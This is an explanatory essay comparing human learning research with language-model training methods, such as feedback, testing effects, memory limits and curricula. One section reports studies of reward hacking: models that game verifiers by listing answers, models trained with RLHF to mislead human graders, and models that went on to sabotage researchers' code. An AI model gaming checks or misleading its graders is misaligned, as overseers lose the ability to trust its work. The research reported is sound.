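|---|---|
| 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |

*DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) discards any group whose attempts are all correct or all wrong, and samples more questions to replace it. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from the questions it always gets wrong.

A clerk could learn a lot from eight failures of this kind. If the clerk answered "free" every time, they must be overlooking the battery, and a supervisor who reads the answers can tell them so in one sentence. The score doesn't include this information. Even a clerk who hears only "wrong" eight times will start looking for something else that might matter, because they remember their earlier attempts. In GRPO, the model makes each attempt without seeing the others, so it can't compare them.

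### Learning from wrong answers alone

The signal vanishes because GRPO compares attempts with each other. With a different calculation, a model can learn from failure. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two models on mathematics by penalizing their wrong answers and ignoring their correct ones. They trained other copies using only the copies' own correct answers.

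The models that learned only from mistakes improved whether they had one attempt at a question or as many as 256, and they often matched or beat models trained in the usual way. Rewarding only correct answers improved the first attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed, because the answers became less varied.

A penalty moves probability from the wrong answer mostly to alternatives the model already finds plausible. If a model gives "free" a probability of 79%, "£4" 20% and "£8" 1%, then penalising "free" mainly benefits "£4". If the model finds "£8" more plausible than "£4", the same penalty mainly benefits "£8", which is also wrong. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this training refines what a model already knows instead of adding new behaviour. Similarly, the clerk who is told "wrong" can identify the charge when the only possible answers are "free"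 and "£4", but can't learn the exception for batteries from that word alone.

In *How Much Do LLMs Learn from Negative Examples?* (2025), Hamdan and Yuret trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that plausible wrong answers, or near misses, had the most influence. Training on correct answers did little to make near misses less probable. Learning a rule with an exception probably requires near misses too, because an £80 order with a battery differs from a free order in only one respect.

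Results like these call for caution because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models that Zhu and colleagues used, also improves when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did not have this effect on models from other families, such as Llama. We wouldn't expect a clerk to learn the delivery rule from random marks. Training must have brought out abilities the Qwen model already had, so an improvement doesn't show that it learned anything from the content of its feedback. Experiments on feedback need a random-reward condition, or models from several families, before their results can be compared with human learning.

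### Feedback in words

Developers can also give a model the kind of feedback that helps people most. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, started with models that had stopped improving when trained on scores alone and still failed certain problems every time. The models could correct some of their failed attempts when given written critiques of them. The researchers then trained models on both the first attempts and the corrected ones. Average accuracy was about 4 to 5 percentage points higher than with the other methods they tried. The corrections provided successful attempts at problems where the usual method would have had only failures to compare.

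*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) uses feedback to identify which part of an attempt went wrong. The method resembles the one Shenfeld and colleagues used to teach facts about disasters, but here the copy of the model that acts as the teacher receives the model's attempt and the feedback on it, such as the error message from a crashed program.

A model might write, "£80 is over £50, so delivery is free," and receive the feedback that the order contains a battery. Given that feedback, the copy should still assign a high probability to the first half of the sentence but not to the second. Training would then barely change the first half and make "free" less probable. A score of 0 would have penalised both halves equally. On science questions, tool use and programming, models trained this way were more accurate than models trained on scores and needed fewer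 attempts to learn.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), Song and colleagues compare two ways of training a model on the same written feedback. One trains the model to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would have given after reading the feedback. The other trains it to predict the feedback. Both did better than the standard methods on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Lampinen and colleagues had their agents do something similar to the second method, using explanations instead of feedback.

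In these experiments, written feedback contains more information than a score, often including the writer's own knowledge. The same is true of a human teacher's feedback. But the experiments don't show whether a critique is better than a corrected answer from the same source. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) come closer to answering this in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They collected questions with solutions of mixed quality and had GPT-4o write a critique of each solution. Some models learned to write the critique when given the question and solution. Others learned to write solutions, including ones GPT-4o had written.

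The models then had to solve new mathematics problems instead of critiquing solutions. Those trained on critiques scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher across six sets of problems. The result held for several base models, including one from outside the Qwen family, which makes the random-reward explanation less worrying. In a follow-up, the team trained a model on critiques of many different solutions to a single problem, and its mathematics scores rose by an average of 15 points. Such a large gain from one problem suggests that the critiques drew on existing ability more than they taught new rules.

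This is more like asking the clerk to mark a colleague's orders than giving the clerk corrective feedback, because the mistakes belonged to another writer. Students in the experiment by Tithi and colleagues also benefited from correcting errors that weren't their own, provided they already knew the subject fairly well.

A direct replication of the experiment by Butler and colleagues would be easy to design. Several copies of a model would attempt the same questions. For the same mistakes, some copies would receive a verdict, others the correct answer and others an explanation. The test would include repeated questions and new ones that needed the same rule. If the human finding carries over, correct answers and explanations should lead to equal scores on the repeated questions, and explanations should lead to higher scores on the new ones.

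### Reasons for preferring one response

Rules of conduct often have no correct answer to check a response against. Developers instead collect preference judgements, in which a person or a model compares two responses and picks the better one. These judgements are ambiguous in the same way as the clerk's first four orders. If the chosen response is both more honest and longer, the judgement doesn't show which quality counted, and a model trained on it can learn to write longer responses.

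Just and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a reason to each preference judgement. A language model wrote the reasons, and the model being trained learned to produce them as well as to favour the preferred response. It needed fewer judgements to reach the same quality as a model trained without reasons, and its responses were less wordy and contained fewer made-up facts. This is consistent with the view that reasons help a learner choose between rules that fit the same cases.

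The model that wrote the reasons already knew which response had won. As with answer-conditioned chains, it could produce a convincing case for any verdict, and the real judge might have had different reasons. Unlike a clerk, who can ask the supervisor what the objection was, a developer working from old judgements can only guess.

### Passing the check without learning the rule

A learner can satisfy its feedback without learning what the teacher intended, which in machine learning is called reward hacking. For training in which a program accepts or rejects each answer, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as an incorrect answer that the program accepts. This training maximises the chance of acceptance, so it encourages a hack exactly as much as a correct answer.

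Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, measured this on a task where the model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a general rule that tells them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An automatic check then tests whether the rule labels those same trains correctly. Some models listed the answers instead of writing a rule ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on). GPT-5 sometimes disguised its list as a rule by defining eastbound trains as those with certain individually named cars.

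To detect answers that list names instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed every train and car but left properties such as colour unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list fails because its names no longer refer to anything. The table shows results for the hardest 250 tasks.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only by listing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 task |
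| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 tasks |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 tasks |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 tasks |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 tasks |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 tasks |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 tasks |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 tasks |

The original check would have passed GPT-5 nano on about 77% of these tasks, although the model had found a rule for only 3%. The models gave real rules for most of the easy tasks, so they had not simply misunderstood the request. They resorted to lists as the tasks became harder, and GPT-5 mini did so more often when it reasoned for longer.

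Helff and colleagues found no such lists from models that had not had reinforcement learning with automatic checks, though they had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Results varied among the models that had this training. GPT-5 nano produced almost three-quarters of the lists, and two OLMo models produced none. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training than OLMo-3, produced a few.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed trains. For the first 250 steps, the copy with the original check improved both its reward and its score on renamed trains. After that, its reward kept rising while its score on renamed trains levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The copy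 trained with the renamed trains showed almost no gap. The feedback itself had taught the model to list, although each method was run only once.

Checking the outcome is even less useful for deciding whether a model has given the real reasons for a decision. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses policies written as program code, so every decision can be checked exactly. A check of the outcome alone selected the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. An out-of-date policy with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of 124,416 possible cases. A marker who had forgotten about batteries would be working from a similarly incomplete policy and would reward the clerk for forgetting too.

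Better checks help, but they use more computing resources. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that some developers add a second model to judge whether a response meets the intention behind an instruction. That model takes up memory, slows down training, and has weaknesses of its own as a grader.

### Pleasing the marker

People do this as well. Kluger and DeNisi warn that when feedback comes without clear goals, the recipient may pursue goals that the giver didn't intend. Schools have long had this problem on a large scale. Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported in 1991 on an American school district that had switched to a new test. Average scores in third-grade mathematics fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next four years. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, they scored about half a school year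 below earlier pupils who had taken it. Teachers had adapted their lessons to the new test. Bringing back the old test had much the same purpose as renaming the trains, since it kept the subject but changed the details that learners could have prepared for.

Pupils also care about things other than their marks, such as understanding the subject or not being caught out later. A clerk who handed in a list of four orders as "the delivery rule" would know that it wasn't a rule and might be embarrassed. In reinforcement learning, nothing counteracts the reward unless the developer adds something that does or earlier training has made the model less likely to give such an answer.

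When people grade a model's answers, the model can learn to persuade them. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on such feedback and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18.3 on programming.

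What a model learns from a reward can also depend on what the trainer says about it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on coding tasks with tests that the models could cheat. The models learned to cheat, and some then behaved badly in other ways, including trying to sabotage the researchers' own code. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Similarly, someone who bluffs at poker doesn't usually conclude that lying is fine everywhere. For developers, this means that a sentence in the input can change which rule of conduct a model learns from the same reward for the same action.

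## Being tested as a way of learning

A supervisor can find out what a clerk knows by asking the clerk to price an order from memory. Answering may also help the clerk remember the pricing rule later, even if nobody says whether the answer was right. Psychologists have found strong evidence for this testing effect, and some developers have tried to reproduce it by adding questions to a language model's training text. But a model in training already has to predict each word before the training program corrects it, so added questions can't help it in quite the same way they help a person.

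### Recalling a passage instead of rereading it

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down everything they could remember of the other. Nobody told them what they had missed. A third of the students took a final recall test after five minutes, a third after two days and a third after a week. The table shows how much of each passage they remembered.

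| Time of final test | Passage they reread | Passage they recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes later | 81% | 75% |
| Two days later | 54% | 68% |
| One week later | 42% | 56% |

Students did better on an immediate test after rereading a passage, but better on a later test after recalling it. Extra exposure can't explain the later benefit, because students recalled only about 70% of a passage during practice, whereas rereading exposed them to all of it.

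In a second experiment, 180 students each spent four periods on one passage. Some read it in all four, some read it in three and recalled it in the last, and some read it in the first and recalled it in the other three. A week later, the three groups remembered 40%, 56% and 61% of it, respectively. The students who only read had read the passage about 14 times, compared with three or four times for those who recalled it in three periods. The students who only read were also the most confident that they would remember it.

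Rowland (2014), in *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention*, combined 159 results from laboratory experiments that gave testing and restudying equal time. The average effect size was 0.50, but it depended heavily on the conditions.

| Condition | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Final test within a day | 0.41 |
| Final test after a day or more | 0.69 |
| Feedback after the practice test | 0.73 |
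| No feedback, more than 75% correct in practice | 0.56 |
| No feedback, 51–75% correct | 0.29 |
| No feedback, 50% correct or less | 0.03 |

A clerk who gets most practice orders wrong, and never hears the right charge, would do about as well to reread the rule.

Tests also helped more when people had to produce an answer than when they had to recognise it. Among studies with feedback or high practice scores, the effect size was 0.81 for free recall and 0.36 for recognition. This supports the view that the effort of retrieval matters. The effect was no larger when the practice and final tests had the same format, so Rowland found no support for the rival idea that practice tests help by resembling the final test.

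Rowland left out classroom studies, where researchers have less control over what students do. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning*, later combined 222 classroom studies, covering 48,478 students, and found that quizzes improve learning there too.

### Practice tests and new questions

People can remember a passage about sea otters without learning a rule. In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Pan and Rickard (2018) looked at final tests that differed from the practice tests in format, question or required answer. Across 192 results, practice testing led to better final test performance than restudying, with an average effect size of *d* = 0.40.

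Transfer was relatively strong in medical diagnosis and when people had to apply what they had learned or draw inferences from it. For example, people who had recalled a passage about brakes might have to suggest how to make brakes more effective. Transfer was weakest for material that people had read but not practised, for facts with the question and answer swapped, and for problems taught with worked examples.

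The fine-tuned models in the reversal-curse experiments also failed on reversed questions. But people who took practice tests on word pairs in one direction had an advantage in the other direction too, with effect sizes between 0.48 and 1.01 in the eight results that Pan and Rickard list. With sets of three words, the advantage shrank to between 0.06 and 0.23. The delivery rule connects a total, a battery and a charge, so it may be more like the sets of three. If so, practice at working out charges might do little to help a clerk say what kind of order would produce a given charge.

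Transfer was more likely when people did well in practice, when the new question had the same answer as the old one, and when practice involved more than a bare answer, such as an explanation or fuller feedback. When these conditions were missing, Pan and Rickard often found no transfer after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

The weak result for worked examples is part of a dispute about complex material. In 2015, Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued that the testing effect shrinks or disappears as material becomes more complex, meaning that learners have to consider more pieces of information together. Much of their evidence came from experiments in which students studied worked examples and then either solved practice problems or studied more examples. Jeffrey Karpicke and William Aue replied that this evidence was too narrow,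 because tests had often helped people learn from complicated texts. Pan and Rickard's results give the reply some support, because practice tests helped people learn to diagnose patients, which also requires considering many things together. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why tests do so little after worked examples.

Evidence on learning a rule from cases is even scarcer. In 2011, Sean Kang, Mark McDaniel and Hal Pashler reported that people learned mathematical functions better when they had to predict each output before seeing it than when they saw the inputs and outputs together. Pan and Rickard knew of no other study of this kind and left this one out of their averages. Of the human experiments, it is the most similar to training a language model, which also predicts an output and is then corrected. But the model does this with all its training text, including text that contains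 no questions.

### Why a model cannot simply reread

A person rereading the sentence "Orders with a battery pay £4 at any total" can take in "£4" without first trying to recall it, but a model training on the sentence must predict "£4" first. Training on the same text a second time is therefore not much like rereading it.

Predicting text during training isn't much like a closed-book test. Roediger and Karpicke's students had only a title and a blank sheet of paper, and if they forgot a sentence, they got no help with the next one. A model that predicts a sentence badly still receives the correct one before predicting the next. The students also benefited from recalling the passage without feedback, whereas answering a question doesn't change a model unless someone then trains it.

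Reinforcement learning is closer to a test. A model usually learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, which resembles Rowland's result for people who recalled little and got no feedback. But a correct answer changes the model only because a program rewards it, while people seem to benefit from retrieval itself.

A developer can change the text that comes before the answer. On a help page, "£4" follows a statement of the rule, while in a question it follows the details of an order, which the model will also have in its input when a customer asks. The developer can also choose whether to keep the help page before the question in the same training example, which makes the question open-book, or remove it, which makes the question closed-book. For models, these choices matter much more than whether the text is phrased as a question.

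### Questions a model writes for itself

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, invented 75 news items and wrote five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. Some items were facts, such as a new record for the 100 metres. Others were rules. One defined "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as

$$(x + y) \cdot y$$

and a question asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) × 4 = 28. The team used six Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters.

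With an item in the input, the models with at least 3 billion parameters answered most questions correctly. Fine-tuning them on repeated statements of the news worked poorly. The researchers then had each model write its own training material in three forms:

- paraphrases of the news
- paragraphs about its implications
- questions and answers, which the team called Self-QA

For Self-QA, the model read the news and wrote questions about it. In a separate conversation, it answered each question with the news in its input, but was told not to mention the news. The team then removed the news and fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers. Each form had 1,024 conversations per news item.

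Self-QA worked best and paraphrasing helped least. With the larger models, self-QA came close to in-context learning on mathematics and coding, but did less well on discoveries, records and events. In a human experiment, these results would look like clear evidence that testing works better than restudying.

But the three forms also differed in content. A paraphrase of addiplication only repeats the definition, whereas questions can apply it to different numbers, and the answers included step-by-step reasoning. Self-QA therefore gave the model worked examples as well as questions. Paragraphs about implications also improved results considerably in some of the experiments, although they weren't questions. It would be better to compare a model trained on "What is the addiplication of 3 and 4? 28" with one trained on "The addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28." Only the first would test a person, but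 a model has to predict "28" from nearly the same words in both, so the results might well be almost identical.

When Park and colleagues trained models on questions written by other models, good results required both a capable learner and good questions. The smallest models had trouble using the news even when it was in the prompt, so they could neither write good training material nor learn much from it.

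### When the source comes first

In another version, Park and colleagues put the news item at the beginning of each training example and left the questions and answers unchanged. Learning almost disappeared in models of every size, and with paraphrases and implications as well as Self-QA. The team called this effect contextual shadowing.

Their explanation is that a model can work out the answer from the news, so the answer comes as no surprise and training has little to correct. The arithmetic of the loss shows why this would matter. A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability *p*, training raises its score in proportion to

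$$1 - p$$

To illustrate with invented probabilities, a model asked about the £65 order with a battery might give "£4" a probability of 0.98 when the help page is in view, leaving an adjustment of 0.02. With only the question in view, the probability might be 0.05 and the adjustment 0.95, almost 50 times as large. Open-book training does give the model practice, but at reading the help page.

People can learn without making mistakes. In 2008, Pooja Agarwal and colleagues found that students who answered practice questions with a passage in front of them did about as well a week later as students who answered from memory and then received feedback. Both groups remembered more than students who only studied the passage. A clerk who looks up the battery charge on the help page may remember it next time, even though the page left no room for error. The benefit of open-book practice therefore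 does not seem to carry over to fine-tuning.

Contextual shadowing could also affect ordinary training documents. A textbook often defines a term and then uses it for several pages. The definition makes the later uses easier to predict, so they may add little to what the model can do when the book is not in its context. The same effect may explain why splitting documents into single sentences helped Lampinen and colleagues' models, and why Xu's models failed without their rule sheet.

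The same risk applies to rules of conduct. In deliberative alignment, the developer removes the rules from the input before fine-tuning. If the rules stayed there, the model could learn to follow them by reading them, without memorizing them.

As models got better at answering from their weights during closed-book training, they often got worse at answering with the news in their input. Park and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but longer training often reversed the loss.

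### Questions before reading

In 2009, Lindsey Richland, Nate Kornell and Liche Kao found that trying to answer questions before reading a text helped people remember the answers from it, even though most of their guesses were wrong. The benefit is usually greatest for the material the questions asked about. Questions about concepts don't always produce a benefit, however, and Hausman and Rhodes didn't find one.

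Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tried a related idea to help Llama 2 learn from Wikipedia articles about films of 2023. Standard practice was to train on articles and then fine-tune on questions and answers. The researchers reversed this order and called the method pre-instruction-tuning.

The training set had 1,720 articles with questions. The final test questions were about another 256 articles, and the models never trained on questions about those. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

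| Training | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None, article not in the input | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| None, article in the input | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Practice questions, then questions with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% | Not reported |

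In the third row, the smaller model had trained until it could predict the test articles almost perfectly, yet it answered little more than a quarter of the questions, perhaps because the articles and the questions provide different cues. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* mentions in the middle of a paragraph that Jennifer Lame handled the editing. A model can learn to predict her name from the surrounding text without being able to produce it when asked who edited the film.

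The best training order raised the 7B model's score from 30.3% to 48.1%. Jiang and colleagues think practice questions taught the model how people would ask for information, so that it stored later articles in a more usable form. Giving extra weight in the loss to words that answered questions did not help, which ruled out one simpler explanation. Practice on articles about subjects other than film also helped, giving 36.9% on the film questions, compared with 23.6% for the standard order.

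This differs from the usual effect of prequestions, because the questions were about other articles. It is as if the clerk practised on questions about last year's delivery rules before reading this year's. *Retrieval practice enhances new learning* (Pastötter, 2014) reviews a closer human finding, the forward effect of testing, in which recalling earlier material can improve people's learning of what comes next. But people may benefit partly because a test keeps them attentive, and a model's attention doesn't wander during a long document. The effects in people and models have the same direction, but there is no evidence yet that they have the same cause.

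### Test-enhanced learning for models

Kim and colleagues named their TELLME method after test-enhanced learning and cite Roediger and Karpicke's experiments. They trained models on financial news and medical abstracts, with three questions and answers after each passage. The loss covered the passage and the answers but not the questions.

However, TELLME's questions don't test the passage. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under instructions to ask about general knowledge of the field rather than directly about the text. For example, an article about a French banking bill could lead to a question about how high-frequency trading affects markets. The researchers wanted questions that drew on a model's existing knowledge, because studies of people suggest that open-ended answers improve retention. But in the testing effect, people retrieve what they have just studied. Only about a third of the words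 in TELLME's finance answers also appeared in the articles, and half of those were common words such as "the", so the questions and answers were mostly additional training material.

The headline result, a 23.6% improvement in finance, is a relative gain from one comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.82 with TELLME and 31.41 when it trained on the passages first and the questions afterwards. It scored 37.44 when it trained on the passages alone, which is 1.38 points below TELLME. In medicine, the four main models scored an average of only 0.09 points higher than they had before any extra training, and the 8B model got worse.

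The finance score averages three tests. Two give the model a text to interpret, which is a statement from the US central bank in FOMC and a news headline in NIFTY. The third consists of exam questions the model must answer from its own knowledge. The table shows the 8B model's results. The last row shows the results with questions about the passage itself, which come from an earlier method called InstPT and are left out of the loss as in TELLME.

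| Training | FOMC | NIFTY | Exam questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.04 | 23.72 | 53.45 | 33.07 |
| Passages only | 29.53 | 30.16 | 52.65 | 37.44 |
| Passages, then questions separately | 23.51 | 22.40 | 48.33 | 31.41 |
| TELLME | 31.38 | 31.40 | 53.69 | 38.82 |
| Passages with questions about them | 38.97 | 30.35 | 51.40 | 40.24 |

TELLME raised the exam score by 0.24 points over the untrained model, and by less than one point in each of the other three models. Nearly all the gain came from tests with a text in the input. Questions about the passage gave a higher average than TELLME's general questions in this model, as they did in the 1.7B and 3B models, but lower exam scores. Open-book practice should have roughly this effect, since it trains a model to answer from a text in its input. The comparison is imperfect because the finance articles had about six short questions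 each in the InstPT data and three longer ones in TELLME, but it gives little reason to think that TELLME worked because its questions avoided the passage's content.

Kim and colleagues tested retention in a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. After medical training, its finance score fell by 5.72% when it had learned finance from the passages alone, but by only 0.94% when it had learned with TELLME. TELLME's lead grew from 1.53 to 3.15 points, as expected from the testing effect. But the passages-only version had trained on less material, whereas the human experiments allowed the same time for restudying as for testing. The models' prediction error on financial news, measured as perplexity, rose by 2.5% with TELLME and 2.65% without it, so both versions had forgotten the news itself at almost the same rate.

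### Two meanings of "questions first"

Kim and colleagues also tried putting the questions before the passage, partly because of Jiang and colleagues' results. The average finance score across their four main models fell from 35.49 to 32.67, no better than training on the passages alone. "First" meant something different in each study, so this result may not contradict the earlier finding.

Jiang and colleagues kept questions and articles in separate training examples, so the model trained on a question before it trained on the article. To isolate the effect of order, they varied whether the practice questions came before or after the matching articles. In one version, the model went through a set of questions three times before starting on the matching article, or the reverse. In another, it went through all the questions and articles three times. TELLME put the questions and passage in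 one continuous text, so when the questions came first, the model predicted the passage with the questions and answers in its context. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Questions first | Questions last |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, separate examples, repeats together | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Jiang and colleagues, separate examples, repeated cycles | 45.9% | 43.2% |
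| Kim and colleagues, separate examples | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, same example | 32.7 | 35.5 |

The gap in the second row is small because, after one cycle, every article comes after its questions in either order. In the third row, Kim and colleagues' own data match Jiang and colleagues' finding, though the comparison is less strict because the version with questions first also repeated them alongside the passages. Questions that came earlier in training helped in both studies, and the harm appeared only when they came earlier in the same text.

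The finance tests probably explain much of that harm. With the passage first, every TELLME example gives the model practice at answering a question after reading a financial text, which FOMC and NIFTY also require. Putting the questions first removes that practice. Jiang and colleagues instead measured whether a model could recall facts from an article that was no longer in its input. TELLME's questions did not ask for facts from the passage, so we can't tell from its results which order would teach those facts best. If they had, contextual shadowing suggests that the passage should not have come first, and the model would probably have learned more from answering in a separate example without the passage.

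## Human limits, and gaps in the model experiments

Many explanations of the human findings depend on human limits. People can keep only a few things in mind, they forget, they get bored, and they misjudge how much they know. A teaching method that makes up for one of these limits should help a model only if the model shares that limit. Researchers have tested this by giving networks a human limit and checking whether their learning becomes more like people's.

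### Small working memory

John Sweller's cognitive load theory, from the 1980s, attributes the benefit of worked examples to the small capacity of working memory. A clerk pricing an order has to consider the total, the threshold and the battery together, and this load comes from the rule itself. If the exceptions are on a separate page, turning back and forth adds load from the presentation alone. Learning suffers when the combined load exceeds what the clerk can hold in mind. With practice, the clerk learns to treat the whole rule as a single item, so guidance no longer lightens the load, as in expertise reversal.

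If the theory is right, methods that only lighten the load should do little for a learner with plenty of room. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model managed lists of up to 20. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory made little difference on most tasks. Their scores became more human-like when they had to store what they had read as four short notes and answer from the notes alone. (Psychologists commonly put the capacity of working memory at about four chunks.)

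Transformers do have some limits of this kind. In the N-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one N steps earlier. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) reports that transformers became less accurate as N grew, and attributes this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects a prediction. The large models that Wang and colleagues tested were nearly perfect at the same task, though N was at most three. A lighter memory load is therefore unlikely to explain why worked steps helped Ballout and colleagues' models so much, especially since those models had each short problem in full in their input.

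### Starting small

A small memory might even be an advantage. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn language well because they can take in only small pieces at first, an idea known as "less is more". *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) found what looked like strong support for it.

Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language. Such a network reads one word at a time and carries forward a record of its previous state. The sentences could contain relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", so a verb could be far from its subject. The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points in each of four further phases.

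But children hear complex sentences from the start, so Elman also tried keeping the full language and limiting the network's memory. In the first phase, he erased the network's record of earlier words after every third or fourth word. He then lengthened this window in steps and finally removed the limit. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network again learned the language. The short window worked much like simple sentences, because it hid the long-distance patterns until the network had learned the short ones.

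Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the advantage of starting with simple sentences. They trained 20 networks in each condition on six similar languages, and starting simple never gave better results. It was especially harmful on the language most like Elman's. They did find a benefit in one extreme case, where every sentence was complex and the main clause was unrelated to the clause inside it.

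When Rohde and Plaut used training settings like Elman's, networks that started with the full language still did better. But their error was about 21 times as large as with Rohde and Plaut's own settings (0.088 vs. 0.0042). Elman's network may therefore have failed on the full language because of how he trained it.

A longer study, Rohde and Plaut's *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), also tested limited memory. It found that neither limited memory nor simplified sentences were necessary, and that both hindered learning as the languages became more like English, with restrictions on meaning as well as grammar. Recurrent networks tend to learn short-range patterns first anyway, so they don't need simplified sentences or limited memory to make them do so.

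### Fading memory in a transformer

Transformers are a better test of the idea, because an ordinary transformer has exact access to every token in its input and no built-in preference for recent ones. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, made a small transformer's memory fade. They multiplied the attention to each earlier token by a number that depends on its distance *d*:

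$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < E \\ 1 - \left(\dfrac{d-E+1}{n-E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & \text{if } E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the model's window, *E* is the length of a buffer in which nothing fades, α sets the strength of the fading, and *e* is about 2.718. With a window of 110 tokens, a buffer of 10 and α = 2, a token nine places back keeps its full weight, one 10 places back keeps 57%, one 19 places back 35%, and one 59 places back 12%.

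Without the buffer, fading made the models worse, and they began to misspell words, because a word often spans several tokens. With a buffer of 10 tokens, they predicted text slightly better than models with perfect memory. They also got better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, by 1.04 percentage points after training on 10 million words and 2.30 points after 100 million.

Giving the same models a human limit, fading memory, improved their learning but did not make them behave more like people. Readers usually slow down at words that are hard to predict, so a model's probabilities can help predict how long people spend on each word. Fading memory made these predictions worse on two sets of reading data.

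Thamma and Heilbron's simplest explanation for why fading memory helps is that most grammatical connections are between nearby words. Fading memory builds this into the model, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn it from data. They expect the benefit to shrink when models are trained on the far larger amounts of text that developers normally use. They can't rule out the more interesting possibility that losing the exact words forces a model to find abstract patterns.

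*Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory limits across two model sizes and three text collections. None of the limited models predicted reading times significantly better than an ordinary transformer. Those with strict cut-offs, which let each layer look back only a few tokens, did significantly worse in every setting.

Elman's growing memory has also had mixed results in transformers. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) found that a memory limit that relaxed during training led to better grammar than a fixed limit or none. Bu and colleagues did not get this result when the limit depended on distance, but they did when forgetting depended on the words in between. However, they tested the fixed limits only at the end of training and the changing ones after every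 pass, so the comparison isn't quite even. Some memory limits help small models learn grammar from small amounts of text, but the benefit depends heavily on the details.

### Ordered material and the amount of language

The BabyLM competitions have tested Elman's other method, starting with simple material, on a much larger scale. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best language model on only 10 million or 100 million words of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 of the 31 papers in the first competition tried some kind of curriculum. Teams ordered sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or predictability. Most found no consistent improvement, including a team that compared many kinds of curriculum with careful controls.

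In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon report that ordering the training data by hand still gave no consistent benefit in later competitions, while ordering it by how it affected the model's predictions made a substantial difference. Two winning entries in the third competition used a related idea. They trained models to fill in hidden words, and hid words less often once the model could predict them easily. What people find difficult may be a poor guide to what a model needs next, so a textbook's order may not carry over to language models even if the principle of adjusting to the learner does.

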